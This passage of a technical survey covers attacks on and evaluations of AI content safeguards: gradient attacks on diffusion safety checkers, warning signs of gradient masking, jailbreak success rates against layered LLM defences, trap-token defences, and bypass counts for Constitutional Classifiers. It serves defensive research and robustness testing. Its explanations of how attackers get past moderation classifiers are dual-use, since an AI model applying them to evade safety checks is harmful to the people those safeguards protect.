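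A search like this could succeed by fooling Q16, so four vision-language models also judged the pictures. The share that at least two of them flagged as inappropriate fell from 31% to 5%, so most of the improvement was real. However, Q16 detects nudity poorly. On a test set of explicit and ordinary pictures, it was right only 45% of the time, compared with 94% for a classifier that Peng and colleagues trained. When they used their own classifier in the search, the share of pictures from sexual prompts that it rated unsafe fell from 69% to 2%.

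The method also worked on newer generators, though less completely on some. The share of images that Q16 classified as unsafe fell from 91% to 15% on SDXL and from 44% to 3% on FLUX, a model with 12 billion parameters. Memory use rose from about 8 GB to 13 GB on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 35 GB to 68 GB on FLUX. Such a small increase over 50 steps suggests that the software uses checkpointing.

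### Stopping the gradient early

A year earlier, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of gradient to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT, generates a picture in 50 steps, scores it with a differentiable reward and adjusts small matrices added to the network's weights. It uses checkpointing for the backward pass. A variant sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. The next table shows the effect of K when the reward was a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

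| Steps the gradient passes through | Preference score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

The full gradient improved the model, but a gradient through only the last step improved it much more in the same number of training rounds. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew explosively as K, the number of final steps the gradient passes through, increased. Tightly capping the gradient's length helped training a great deal when K was 50 but made almost no difference when K was 1.

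Truncation can work at all because the weights act at every step. The prompt embedding does too, so one formula covers both. Let step t turn the latent x_t into x_{t−1}, and let A_t and B_t be the Jacobians of that step with respect to the latent and the embedding c. Then

$$\nabla_c L = \sum_{t=1}^{50} B_t^{\top} A_{t-1}^{\top}\cdots A_1^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_0} L .$$

The term for t = 1 passes only through the final step, and the term for t = 50 passes through all of them. If every A were 1.1 and every B were 1, the terms would add up to about 1,164, of which the final step would contribute 1, so truncating to one step would discard almost the whole gradient. Clark and colleagues did find that the one-step gradient was nearly perpendicular to the gradients for K above 30. Since the one-step gradient trained the model better, the terms that pass through many steps probably change too sharply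 to guide updates of a useful size.

Unlike the embedding, the starting noise enters only once, before the first denoising step, so its gradient consists only of the longest product, which runs through every step. Truncating backpropagation would make this gradient zero. A search over the starting noise therefore has to backpropagate through all the steps, even though a search over the embedding can use a truncated gradient.

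In their safety experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator using a classifier for sexual content as the reward. For the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits, and the fine-tuned model drew swimsuits laid flat. They give no success rate, so the result shows that the gradient can steer the model correctly on an ambiguous prompt, but not how reliably. Two of their other experiments show the risk of trusting the score. A model trained to make an image classifier mistake other animals for cats kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, and a model trained for beauty ended up drawing nearly the same picture every time.

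### Scoring a preview of the picture

The gradient can avoid the long path altogether if the checker scores an estimate of the finished picture. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compute this estimate from the current noisy latent as

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\, s(x_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

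where s is the network's estimate of the direction towards more likely images and ᾱ_t falls as the noise increases. The safety score of this preview gives a gradient for the embedding, which the generator then uses for the next step. However many steps remain, the gradient passes through the denoising network only once.

On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of pictures without detectable nudity rose from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. The same detector supplied the gradient and scored the pictures, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. For violence, Na and colleagues used different models for the gradient and the scoring, and the share of safe pictures still rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. Generating four pictures took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16, and memory use rose from 8 GB to 45 GB, or 23 GB in half precision.

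The gradient is exact for the preview but only approximate for the finished picture. Clark and colleagues point out that early previews are blurry and unlike the pictures ordinary classifiers were trained on, so the score itself may be unreliable when the noise is strong.

### Why the attacker's search is harder

An attacker using a commercial service can't reverse these methods just by changing the sign of the gradient, because they all need the models' weights and change quantities that the user can't set. The embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 59,136 numbers, which a gradient can move in any direction, while prompts can produce only a finite set of embeddings. The best embedding may therefore correspond to no prompt, and the nearest real prompt may produce a different picture. Peng and colleagues worked on the embedding because optimising words directly is hard.

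The defender also has an easier goal than an attacker. The defender needs only a harmless picture, and prompt-noise optimisation allows a looser match with the prompt to get one. An attacker needs a picture that passes the checker and is still harmful, so the 1% that remained unsafe in the defensive search doesn't indicate how often a search for bypasses would fail.

An attacker who sees only the released image has no access to gradients. Each response still reveals whether the image passed the checker, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that attackers can use repeated attempts to locate the checker's decision boundary. Attackers can also optimise prompts on an open model and try them on another, but the results vary widely. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five current generators without safeguards and found that 45% to 60% of the prompts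 in one set built against older models produced pornographic output, compared with 1% to 26% in another.

### Judging safety inside the generator

Many recent defences act before the picture is finished. *InGuard*, from Alibaba, applies one small classifier to the prompt embedding and another to a preview of the latent, after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps. Between the two checks, it edits the embeddings of risky prompts. Across the five generators, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely, counting blocked requests as safe. A conventional pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture, did about as well, at 97.0% to 98.8%. The systems differed more on harmless requests, of which the conventional pair blocked or noticeably altered about 10% and *InGuard* 2.6% to 4.5%. They used different thresholds, so the position of the classifiers may not explain all of this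 difference.

Checking earlier in the pipeline shortens the gradient's path for an attacker who has the weights. A score on the prompt embedding depends only on the text encoder, so the gradient doesn't pass through any denoising steps and the problems of long chains disappear. A score computed halfway through generation removes the later half of the path. In both cases, the prompt's words are still discrete. The picture also now has to pass several checks, and an input change that lowers one score may raise another.

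Other detectors use different signals from the generator. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the noise that the network predicts at each step, and *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses early outputs together with the layers that link words to regions of the picture. Strong noise hides much of the content in early outputs, so *FlowGuard* (2026) blurs the noise away and replaces the decoder with a linear approximation. A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so an attack could easily pass gradients through this approximation.

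Defences that edit the embedding change both the picture and the gradient. *Keep It CALM* (2026) examines a projection that removes the part of an embedding lying along unsafe directions. The projection altered unsafe prompts more than harmless ones for three text encoders. A fixed projection has a zero derivative along the directions it removes, and this zero is accurate, as it is for the averaging purifier. InGuard's editing step replaces an older rule that switched the edit for each word fully on or off at a threshold. The new rule smoothly blends the edited and unedited versions, which restores a derivative where the switch had none, but a threshold still determines whether a prompt is edited at all.

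Some generators now compute a safety gradient while generating images. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) subtracts the gradient of an unsafe concept's probability during denoising, and Na and colleagues' method uses a safety gradient to move the embedding. Differentiating through either generator requires second derivatives, as it does for guided purifiers.

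Selecting among candidates adds new breaks in the gradient path. *SPOT* (2026) has a language model propose safer rewrites of the prompt, picks one and checks the resulting picture. SafeGuider searches through a limited number of changes to the embedding. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs the picture during denoising and accepts a repair only if it improves safety without losing quality or fidelity to the prompt. The derivative of each selection is zero and therefore uninformative, as it is for a purifier that returns the nearer of two stored pictures.

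Disciplined Diffusion scores the prompt embedding and blurs the regions of the picture that contribute most to the unsafe content, instead of returning a black image. On four sets of prompts, it removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for a standard safety checker. Zhang and colleagues expect the blurring to deny attackers the yes-or-no signal, but an attacker who sees the blur still learns that the prompt crossed a threshold. Their tests used prompts that earlier researchers had published, so they don't measure how well the blurring resists an attacker who adapts to it.

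## How to tell a stalled attack from a robust pipeline

Testers can often tell a stalled search from real robustness by comparing attacks when they know which should succeed more often. Athalye and colleagues list five results that contradict such expectations and so suggest a problem with the gradient, but they warn that the list may not cover every case.

### Five warning signs

The first sign of a stalled attack is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, such as PGD. PGD could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it succeeds less often, it is probably stuck. Small differences mean little, especially when the purifier is random. On 200 pictures with robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testers, recommends comparing attacks picture by picture. If two attacks each fool a system on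 half the pictures, but on different halves, the system has failed on all of them. Prompts have no clear equivalent of a single small step, because replacing one token can change the whole reply.

Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them. In *Keep It Real*, the Hyperprior compressor resisted attacks that used its own gradient but failed against black-box attacks. For CRDR, the exact gradient gave the strongest attack or came a close second, as expected without gradient masking. With a random purifier, a black-box attack that submits many variants may win by chance because the noise varies. The comparison is much weaker evidence when the generator is a language model, because the gradient through the token choices is only approximate, so a search that learns from scores may do better regardless of how robust the classifier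 is.

An attack that can change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. Defense-GAN failed this test because it still labelled over 90% of digits correctly under an unlimited attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* ran unlimited attacks on six published image classifiers, and for each one the attack failed on at least two of ten pictures. The paper concludes that the robustness figures for these classifiers are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but it could get stuck far from the original picture and still search well within a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Unlimited attacks should also be expected to always succeed only when the goal is evasion. When the attacker wants harmful output that passes a checker, there may be no such output to find, however freely the prompt can change.

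Random search is a fourth comparison. If 100,000 random changes within the limit include one that fools the system, a gradient attack should have found one too. With a random purifier, some tries may succeed through lucky noise, so the tester has to score each apparent success again. Finding nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because 100,000 tries can cover very little of the search space. For example, a six-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10²⁷ possible versions.

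The last sign of a stalled attack is that a higher limit on the size of the change doesn't increase the success rate. A larger limit permits everything that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. A real attack may still fail to benefit because of its settings. For example, ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 20/255, so raising the limit from 20/255 to 40/255 makes no difference. For prompts, the limit is usually the number of tokens, and each extra token also makes the search harder.

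*Indicators of Attack Failure* automates some of this work with six tests. One test samples 100 inputs very close to the original and flags a problem if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. It flagged a defence whose activation function makes the loss jump around, and a corrected attack cut that defence's robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. A random purifier could trigger the same flag unless the tester holds its noise fixed. Another test detects attacks that find an adversarial image but return a later one that isn't adversarial. The PGD code in four widely used libraries had this fault at the time. Saving the best image fixes it, as long as the system is deterministic.

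### Testing each stage

In a two-stage system, the five signs can show that something is wrong but not where. A tester who has both models can narrow down the location.

Attacking the classifier alone, with the same loss and step size, tests everything except the generator. Small changes easily fool an ordinary image classifier, so if this attack fails, the fault is probably in the loss, the attack code or the classifier's gradient. A classifier trained on adversarial images may instead resist the attack because it is robust. If the attack succeeds, the tester should run the altered images through the full pipeline, because any that still change the classifier's decision prove that the pipeline has adversarial inputs. With text, the tester can give the classifier blends of tokens, but the attack may then succeed only with blends that match no real text.

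The tester can also record the gradient's size at the classifier's output, the generator's output, every few generator steps and the input. A gradual decline suggests a long chain of steps that each shrink the gradient. A sudden fall to exactly zero suggests a threshold, a clipped value, a token choice or a rounding error. A gradient of normal size may still be wrong.

Finite differences test whether it is right. The tester moves the input slightly in both directions and measures the change in the loss:

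$$\frac{L_r(x+\eta v)-L_r(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\;\approx\; v^{\top} g .$$

Here g is the computed gradient, v is the direction of the change, η is a small number, and L_r is the loss with the random numbers r held fixed. The left side needs only two forward runs, so faults in the backward calculation can't affect it.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of the gradient's length, so rounding errors can hide it. Moving along the computed gradient gives a clearer signal but can miss a component that the code has left out, so it is worth trying both. An error of 10⁻⁷ in each loss can shift the estimated slope by 0.0001 when η is 0.001, but by 1 when η is 10⁻⁷. If η is too large, the curvature of the loss between the two points distorts the estimate. A tester can try several values of η and look for a range in which the slopes agree.

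A gradient that passes this check is correct but not necessarily useful. At the step where a language model picks a token, the finite difference and the derivative are usually both zero, so the gradient passes but doesn't help the search. BPDA and straight-through gradients normally fail the check because they are deliberate approximations, but they can still guide an attack.

Repeating the backward pass in 64-bit arithmetic on a few inputs shows whether rounding errors are distorting the gradient. If the gradient changes a lot, the original was unreliable. If it stays the same, the code may still contain a mistake that affects both versions.

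### An invented example

The following system is invented and small enough to check by hand. Its purifier takes a picture of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. It starts with h equal to the picture and repeats this step 40 times for each pixel i:

$$h_i \leftarrow 0.5\,\bar h + 0.3\,x_i + 0.1 + \text{noise},$$

where h̄ is the average of h₁ and h₂. The classifier's score is 40h₁ − 30h₂ − 4.6, and its label is correct while the score is above zero. For the picture (0.5, 0.5), the score averages 0.40 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attack may change each pixel by up to 0.03. PGD in half precision leaves the picture exactly as it was, so the system appears robust.

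An attack on the classifier alone changes the picture to (0.47, 0.53) and lowers the classifier's score to −1.7. The same picture also fools the full system of purifier and classifier, with an average score of −0.23. So an adversarial input exists, and the attack on both models failed to find it.

The recorded gradients show where the signal disappears. At the purifier's output, the gradient is (40, −30). Further back, its two entries are equal.

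| Steps back through the purifier | Each entry, half precision | Each entry, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 0.0000048 | 0.0000048 |
| 30 | 0 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 (the input) | 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² |

With 64-bit arithmetic, the attack no longer stalls, but it lowers both pixels and reduces the score only to 0.22. Two of the warning signs are now absent, because raising the limit to 0.1 lowers the score to −0.20 and removing the limit lowers it much further. A tester who stopped here might conclude that rounding was the only fault and that the system resists changes of 0.03.

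Finite differences contradict this. With the noise fixed, raising the first pixel by 0.001 raises the score by 0.0135, and raising the second by 0.001 lowers it by 0.0075. The true gradient is therefore (13.5, −7.5), while the code returned 4.5 × 10⁻¹² for both pixels. If each run had used new noise, the two scores would typically have differed by about 0.14 by chance, which would have hidden both changes.

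The attack stalled because the code computes only part of the gradient. The picture enters the purifier at every step through the term 0.3xᵢ, but the code treats this term as a constant and backpropagates only through h. DiffBreak corrected the same kind of fault in guided purifiers. When the gradient also includes the 0.3xᵢ term, PGD finds (0.47, 0.53), even in half precision.

### Faults in recent tests

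The published test of CLIPure, the purifier that adjusts a picture's embedding, had a similar fault. When Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the full gradient, the robust accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

CLIPure improves an embedding by repeatedly moving it along the gradient of a guidance score S. For an embedding e of one number and a step size η, one update and its derivative are

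$$e \leftarrow e + \eta\,S'(e), \qquad 1 + \eta\,S''(e).$$

As with guided purifiers, standard software leaves out the second derivative by default, so the attack uses a derivative of 1. If ηS″ were −1.5, the true derivative would be −0.5, and the attack would move in the wrong direction. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that averaging over more random runs can't restore the missing term. A gradient-free attack doesn't need that term and might have exposed the problem sooner.

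Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, combines predictions made at several noise levels. One version had 88.27% robust accuracy in the main test, which approximated the gradient with a single step. It had 71.09% in a stricter test on 128 images, which computed the gradient through the whole purification process. The two tests used different attacks, so the change in gradient may not explain the whole gap. Wesego and Rooshenas had checked for blocked gradients by removing a step that detaches part of the calculation, which lowered accuracy by less than two points. But that check used the single-step approximation, so it couldn't reveal what the approximation missed. A version with an added model of adversarial changes scored about 87% in both main tests, which is better evidence of robustness.

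*FlowPure* (2025) uses a related comparison, treating a small gap between BPDA and a stronger attack as a sign of little gradient masking. But the gap can also be small because both attacks use poor gradients, and the stronger attack, DiffHammer, had faulty gradients in its original code. *PurSAMERE* fixes the random seed for both the purifier and the attack, and runs up to 200 attack steps. This rules out noisy gradients as the reason for a failed attack, but the attack still relies on BPDA, so it could fail because BPDA's gradient approximation is inaccurate.

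The attack software needs testing as well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all perturbation sizes, to the best result any attack achieved. APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who used the second library could have mistaken a weak implementation for a strong defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying a new attack on deliberately broken models. For a two-stage system, a tester could block part of the purifier's gradient and see whether the checks detect it.

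Standard training methods need the same scrutiny as unusual defences. TRADES is a well-established method for training robust classifiers, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that it masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings. Finding no gradient masking in one model therefore doesn't rule it out in others trained by the same method.

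### When the checks find no masking

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) report that these checks supported a defence. Each of their classifiers uses a generative model to estimate how probable the picture and each possible label are together, then picks the label with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues tested four designs on handwritten digits and on a simpler task of telling aeroplanes from frogs.

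To check for masking, they compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores. On digits, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, PGD left between 2.3% and 29.7% of pictures correctly classified, depending on the design, while SPSA left between 55.9% and 79.0%. On aeroplanes and frogs, with a limit of 0.05, the ranges were 67.3% to 83.9% for PGD and 95.2% to 96.4% for SPSA. PGD, which uses the exact gradient, was the stronger attack in every case, which is the opposite of the second warning sign. The comparison is weaker evidence on the second task, because SPSA hardly worked there and so couldn't have exposed masking.

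The researchers also ran PGD on substitute models and tested the altered pictures on the original models. Some substitutes learned from the classifiers' probabilities and others only from their labels. On digits, these attacks left between 48.7% and 68.5% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 5.5% to 30.8% for PGD with the exact gradient. The altered pictures fooled the substitutes almost every time, so the attacks worked but didn't transfer well to the original models.

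Li, Bradshaw and Sharma conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain why their classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. Their results support that conclusion, but the robustness was modest, since PGD fooled one design on nearly 98% of digits. They also say they don't claim robustness to every attack.

Within about a year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published a stronger attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They examined 13 published defences, including this one, and reduced the accuracy of all of them to substantially below what had been claimed. Against the generative classifier, they targeted an important component of the defence and changed the attack's objective.

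Comparing PGD with SPSA and substitute models tests whether the exact gradient is a good guide, but it can't show whether the attack uses the best objective. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of the original tests used a loss that measured success poorly, so even maximizing it perfectly could fail to fool the classifier. Neither a correct gradient nor a finite-difference check fixes such a loss. Testers had already tried attacks meant to be adaptive on nearly all of the 13 defences, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence instead of redesigning it. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

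## What gradient obstacles mean for deployed moderation

In most of the attacks so far, the attackers had the weights of both models. Few people who try to get past a deployed product have them, so the difficulties they face depend largely on what the product reveals.

### Three levels of access

| What the outsider has | What one attempt reveals | Obstacles that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Every intermediate result and gradient | All of them |
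| A service that returns scores | One number for the output | Saturated or rounded scores, repeated outputs, randomness |
| A service that returns an answer or a refusal | Whether the output got through | The threshold, repeated outputs, randomness |

With open weights, an outsider faces every obstacle in the chain but can use the same repairs as a tester. Someone who runs an open generator at home rarely needs to attack the classifier, because they can turn it off. Gradients through the open generator and classifier matter more when someone else offers the same models as a service, since inputs prepared on the open copy may also work on the service.

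An attacker who sees only scores can estimate gradients with finite differences, which avoids faults in the backward pass but takes many queries. Estimating the gradient for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image takes 150,529 queries per step, although estimates along random directions need fewer. Rounding can also flatten the objective, because a service that reports two decimals shows 0.00 for both 0.001 and 0.004.

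When a moderation system returns only "blocked" or "allowed", small changes to the input almost never change the verdict. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, this stops most earlier automated attacks, because they need scores, gradients or written feedback. A refusal may also be ambiguous, since it can come from a prompt check, the generator or the output classifier. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats access to each component as a separate question from access to weights. A service that reveals which component blocked a request gives attackers more information.

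Hiding a classifier's weights doesn't change which texts it misclassifies. If it passes one harmful text in 1,000, someone submitting harmful texts at random would find an error after about 1,000 attempts on average, without using gradients.

### Getting past both models

A bypass needs harmful output that the classifier passes. If 30% of attempts draw harmful output and 10% of those outputs pass, the success rate is

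$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03,$$

or 3%. The 10% must describe the outputs that these particular attempts produce. A tester who measured the classifier on ordinary harmful texts might find a 10% miss rate, while the classifier missed 40% of the outputs from successful attacks on the generator. The true success rate would then be 12%.

Correlation between the two models' errors can be put into the same calculation. Let a be the share of attempts on which the generator fails, b the share on which the classifier would fail, and φ their correlation. Both fail on a share of

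$$ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)} .$$

With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and φ = 0.3, the result is 7.1%, more than twice the 3% that independence would give.

Correlations of that size are realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguards on one open model, in which all fifteen comparable pairs had correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Almost all of these correlations disappeared after the researchers grouped the cases by difficulty, so the safeguards may have failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two probes that read the same network and learned from the same data, with a correlation of 0.646 that was only 0.026 above the study's baseline. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one safeguard with a different type may help less than a designer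 expects.

When safeguards' failures are correlated, treating them as independent produces an error that grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion attempts. But if one attempt in 100 has some feature that defeats all ten, the joint failure rate is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher.

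The two requirements can also work against the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its 2025 system, measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions under two known attacks. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An output that passes the classifier may therefore be too poor to use.

Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, after ten attempts and 95% after 100. However, attempts at the same request are rarely independent. Suppose one request in ten has a 30% chance per attempt and the others have none. The average is still 3%, but ten attempts succeed on only 9.7% of requests, and further attempts cannot raise that above 10%.

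### Ten attempts at a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured the effect of repetition. Its defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model reread its reply in a fresh context. If the model judges the reply harmful, the system replaces it with a refusal.

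Two tests used 300 harmful requests on two open models. The first used one fixed prompt per request. In the second, another language model wrote a prompt and revised it using the reply and a judge's verdict, but no gradients, for up to ten attempts. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-7B, up to ten | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, up to ten |
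|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

If attempts were independent and each had the single-attempt chance of success, the layered defence would have failed on 64% of requests for Qwen and 34% for Llama. The actual rates of 45.0% and 11.7% suggest that the defence held on nearly every attempt for some requests. Of the two single defences on Llama, marking the message as data did slightly better than the reminder in the fixed test but much worse over ten attempts.

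The written feedback mattered little. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacking model succeeded against the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. With no defence, it succeeded on 72 and 70. Neither difference was statistically significant, so most of the gain seems to have come from trying again, and making refusals less informative would not have prevented much of it.

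Some of that gain may be spurious. The attack stopped as soon as the judge reported success, and the same judge supplied the final score. If a judge wrongly called 2% of harmless replies harmful, ten attempts would produce at least one false success 18% of the time. Ten attempts give the judge more chances to err than one, so its errors can distort comparisons between the two, although Bayoumi and colleagues say that using one judge throughout leaves comparisons between conditions unaffected.

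They also recorded the replies that the output check blocked, so the joint calculation can use real numbers. With fixed prompts and the input defences in place, 18.3% of requests drew a harmful reply from Qwen. About 53% of those replies passed the check, so 9.7% of requests got a harmful reply through both stages. For Llama, 6.0% of requests drew a harmful reply and two-thirds of those replies passed, giving 4.0%. The check was weak, perhaps because each model was judging its own writing. On Qwen, it still helped more than combining the two input defences, which improved on the better one alone by only two points.

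The paper treats those input defences as sharing a weakness because, under repeated attack on Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past one also got past the other. But the second defence failed on 60.3% of all requests, so an overlap of about 60% would be expected even if the failures were independent. The observed overlap is about 13 points higher.

An earlier version applied its input defences only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version protects every request, but ordinary users have more harmless requests refused. On 250 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Most of the increase came from the input defences.

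### Setting traps for the search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, alter the generator so that an attacker's search goes wrong. They mainly target attacks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and adjust it to make a compliant reply more likely. Snare picks 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tunes the model with several additional losses. One of them is

$$\max\big(0,\; L(S') - L(S) + \gamma\big),$$

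where L is the attacker's loss, S is a suffix, S′ is the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap, and γ is a margin. Training reduces this term by making the trapped suffix look better to the attacker. A second term makes the gradient favour trap tokens. Two more keep the harmful answer unlikely when a trap is present and steer the model towards a harmless reply that doesn't read as a refusal, so an attack that stops at the first non-refusal ends with a useless answer. The defence is deliberate gradient masking, of the kind in which gradients point the wrong way.

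Across five attacks on three open models, the average success rate was 53% without a defence. With Snare, 124 of 1,500 attempts, or 8.27%, still produced harmful replies. Of these attempts, 109 contained enough trap tokens for the system to identify them, leaving 1.00% of all attempts both successful and untraceable. The paper's main comparison with other defences uses the 1.00% figure, which is a fair measure of protection only if the system checks for traps and blocks the prompt before replying. One attack, which optimises suffixes to work across models, accounted for 91 of the 124 successes, all traceable.

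An attacker who knows about the traps can avoid them. In the adaptive tests, the attacker excluded all 100 trap tokens, and the share of prompts containing a trap fell to 1%, so tracing probably wouldn't work against such an attacker. The attack still never succeeded, even with 4,000 steps, which suggests that the model's resistance doesn't depend on the traps alone.

But all the adaptive tests used one attack on one 7-billion-parameter model. With no defence, that attack succeeded only 28% of the time, while two others succeeded 89% and 94% of the time on the same model. The tests also left out the attack that accounted for most of the successes against Snare. The average loss fell from 1.190 after 1,000 steps to 0.952 after 4,000, and was still falling when the longest run ended. The attacker also kept the objective that Snare's training had distorted, whereas Tramèr and colleagues broke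 several defences by choosing a new objective.

There is better evidence that some of the resistance is real. Suffixes built on the undefended models, where no trap could mislead the search, failed on the defended versions. Snare also reduced the success of attacks that don't optimise a suffix, from 38% to 4% for prompts written by people and from 17% to 6% for prompts revised by another language model. An attacker with full knowledge might do better than these attacks did, but probably wouldn't regain all the success that Snare removed.

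Snare's practical value against gradient attacks is narrower. Anyone who can compute a gradient through these models has the weights, and the undefended originals are public. Snare would matter most for a hosted model whose provider keeps the original private.

### What developers have measured

In the 2025 version of *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic paired its output classifier with an input classifier, partly to catch attempts to get past the output check. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public test of the system lasted about 3,700 hours and covered more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one found a universal bypass, a single technique that works across most harmful requests.

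*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs, starting with the 2025 pairing of an input and an output classifier. Human testers looked for techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The last column gives the share of ordinary production traffic that each system refused.

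| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest rate of serious bypasses, 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, and testers in the programme found no universal bypass in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, the counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 bypasses on average, but chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models and some test conditions also differed. Experts outside the programme found universal bypasses for the third design after substantial effort.

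A classifier that reads the request together with the reply can catch replies that look harmless in isolation. But it also gives anyone with the weights a direct gradient from the prompt to the score, which the basic version of Gradient-Based Red Teaming seems to have exploited. Keeping the weights hidden prevents outsiders from computing this gradient.

The final design uses a probe on the language model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier disagreed more often than a pair of separate classifiers did, and combining them blocked more attacks in a test on saved conversations. The researchers chose the combination's weights on the same test set, which favours the combination, although equal weights did nearly as well. A request that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. This weakness also undermined Bayoumi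 and colleagues' first design.

Anthropic gave fewer figures for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new techniques. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin makes a small error more likely to let through a borderline request than a dangerous one. Anthropic widened the margin for the later Fable 5.1, but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

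### Added cost or false assurance

Gradient obstacles arguably count as protection because attackers have limited time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal bypass for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one as on the other. Without scores or gradients, an attacker also has to make many attempts that the provider can see. If the provider suspends an account after ten attempts, the attacker in the 3% example has a 26% chance of succeeding with each account, instead of near certainty.

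In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible at present. It aims to make universal bypasses very hard to develop and to detect successful ones quickly. It keeps customer data for 30 days to help with detection.

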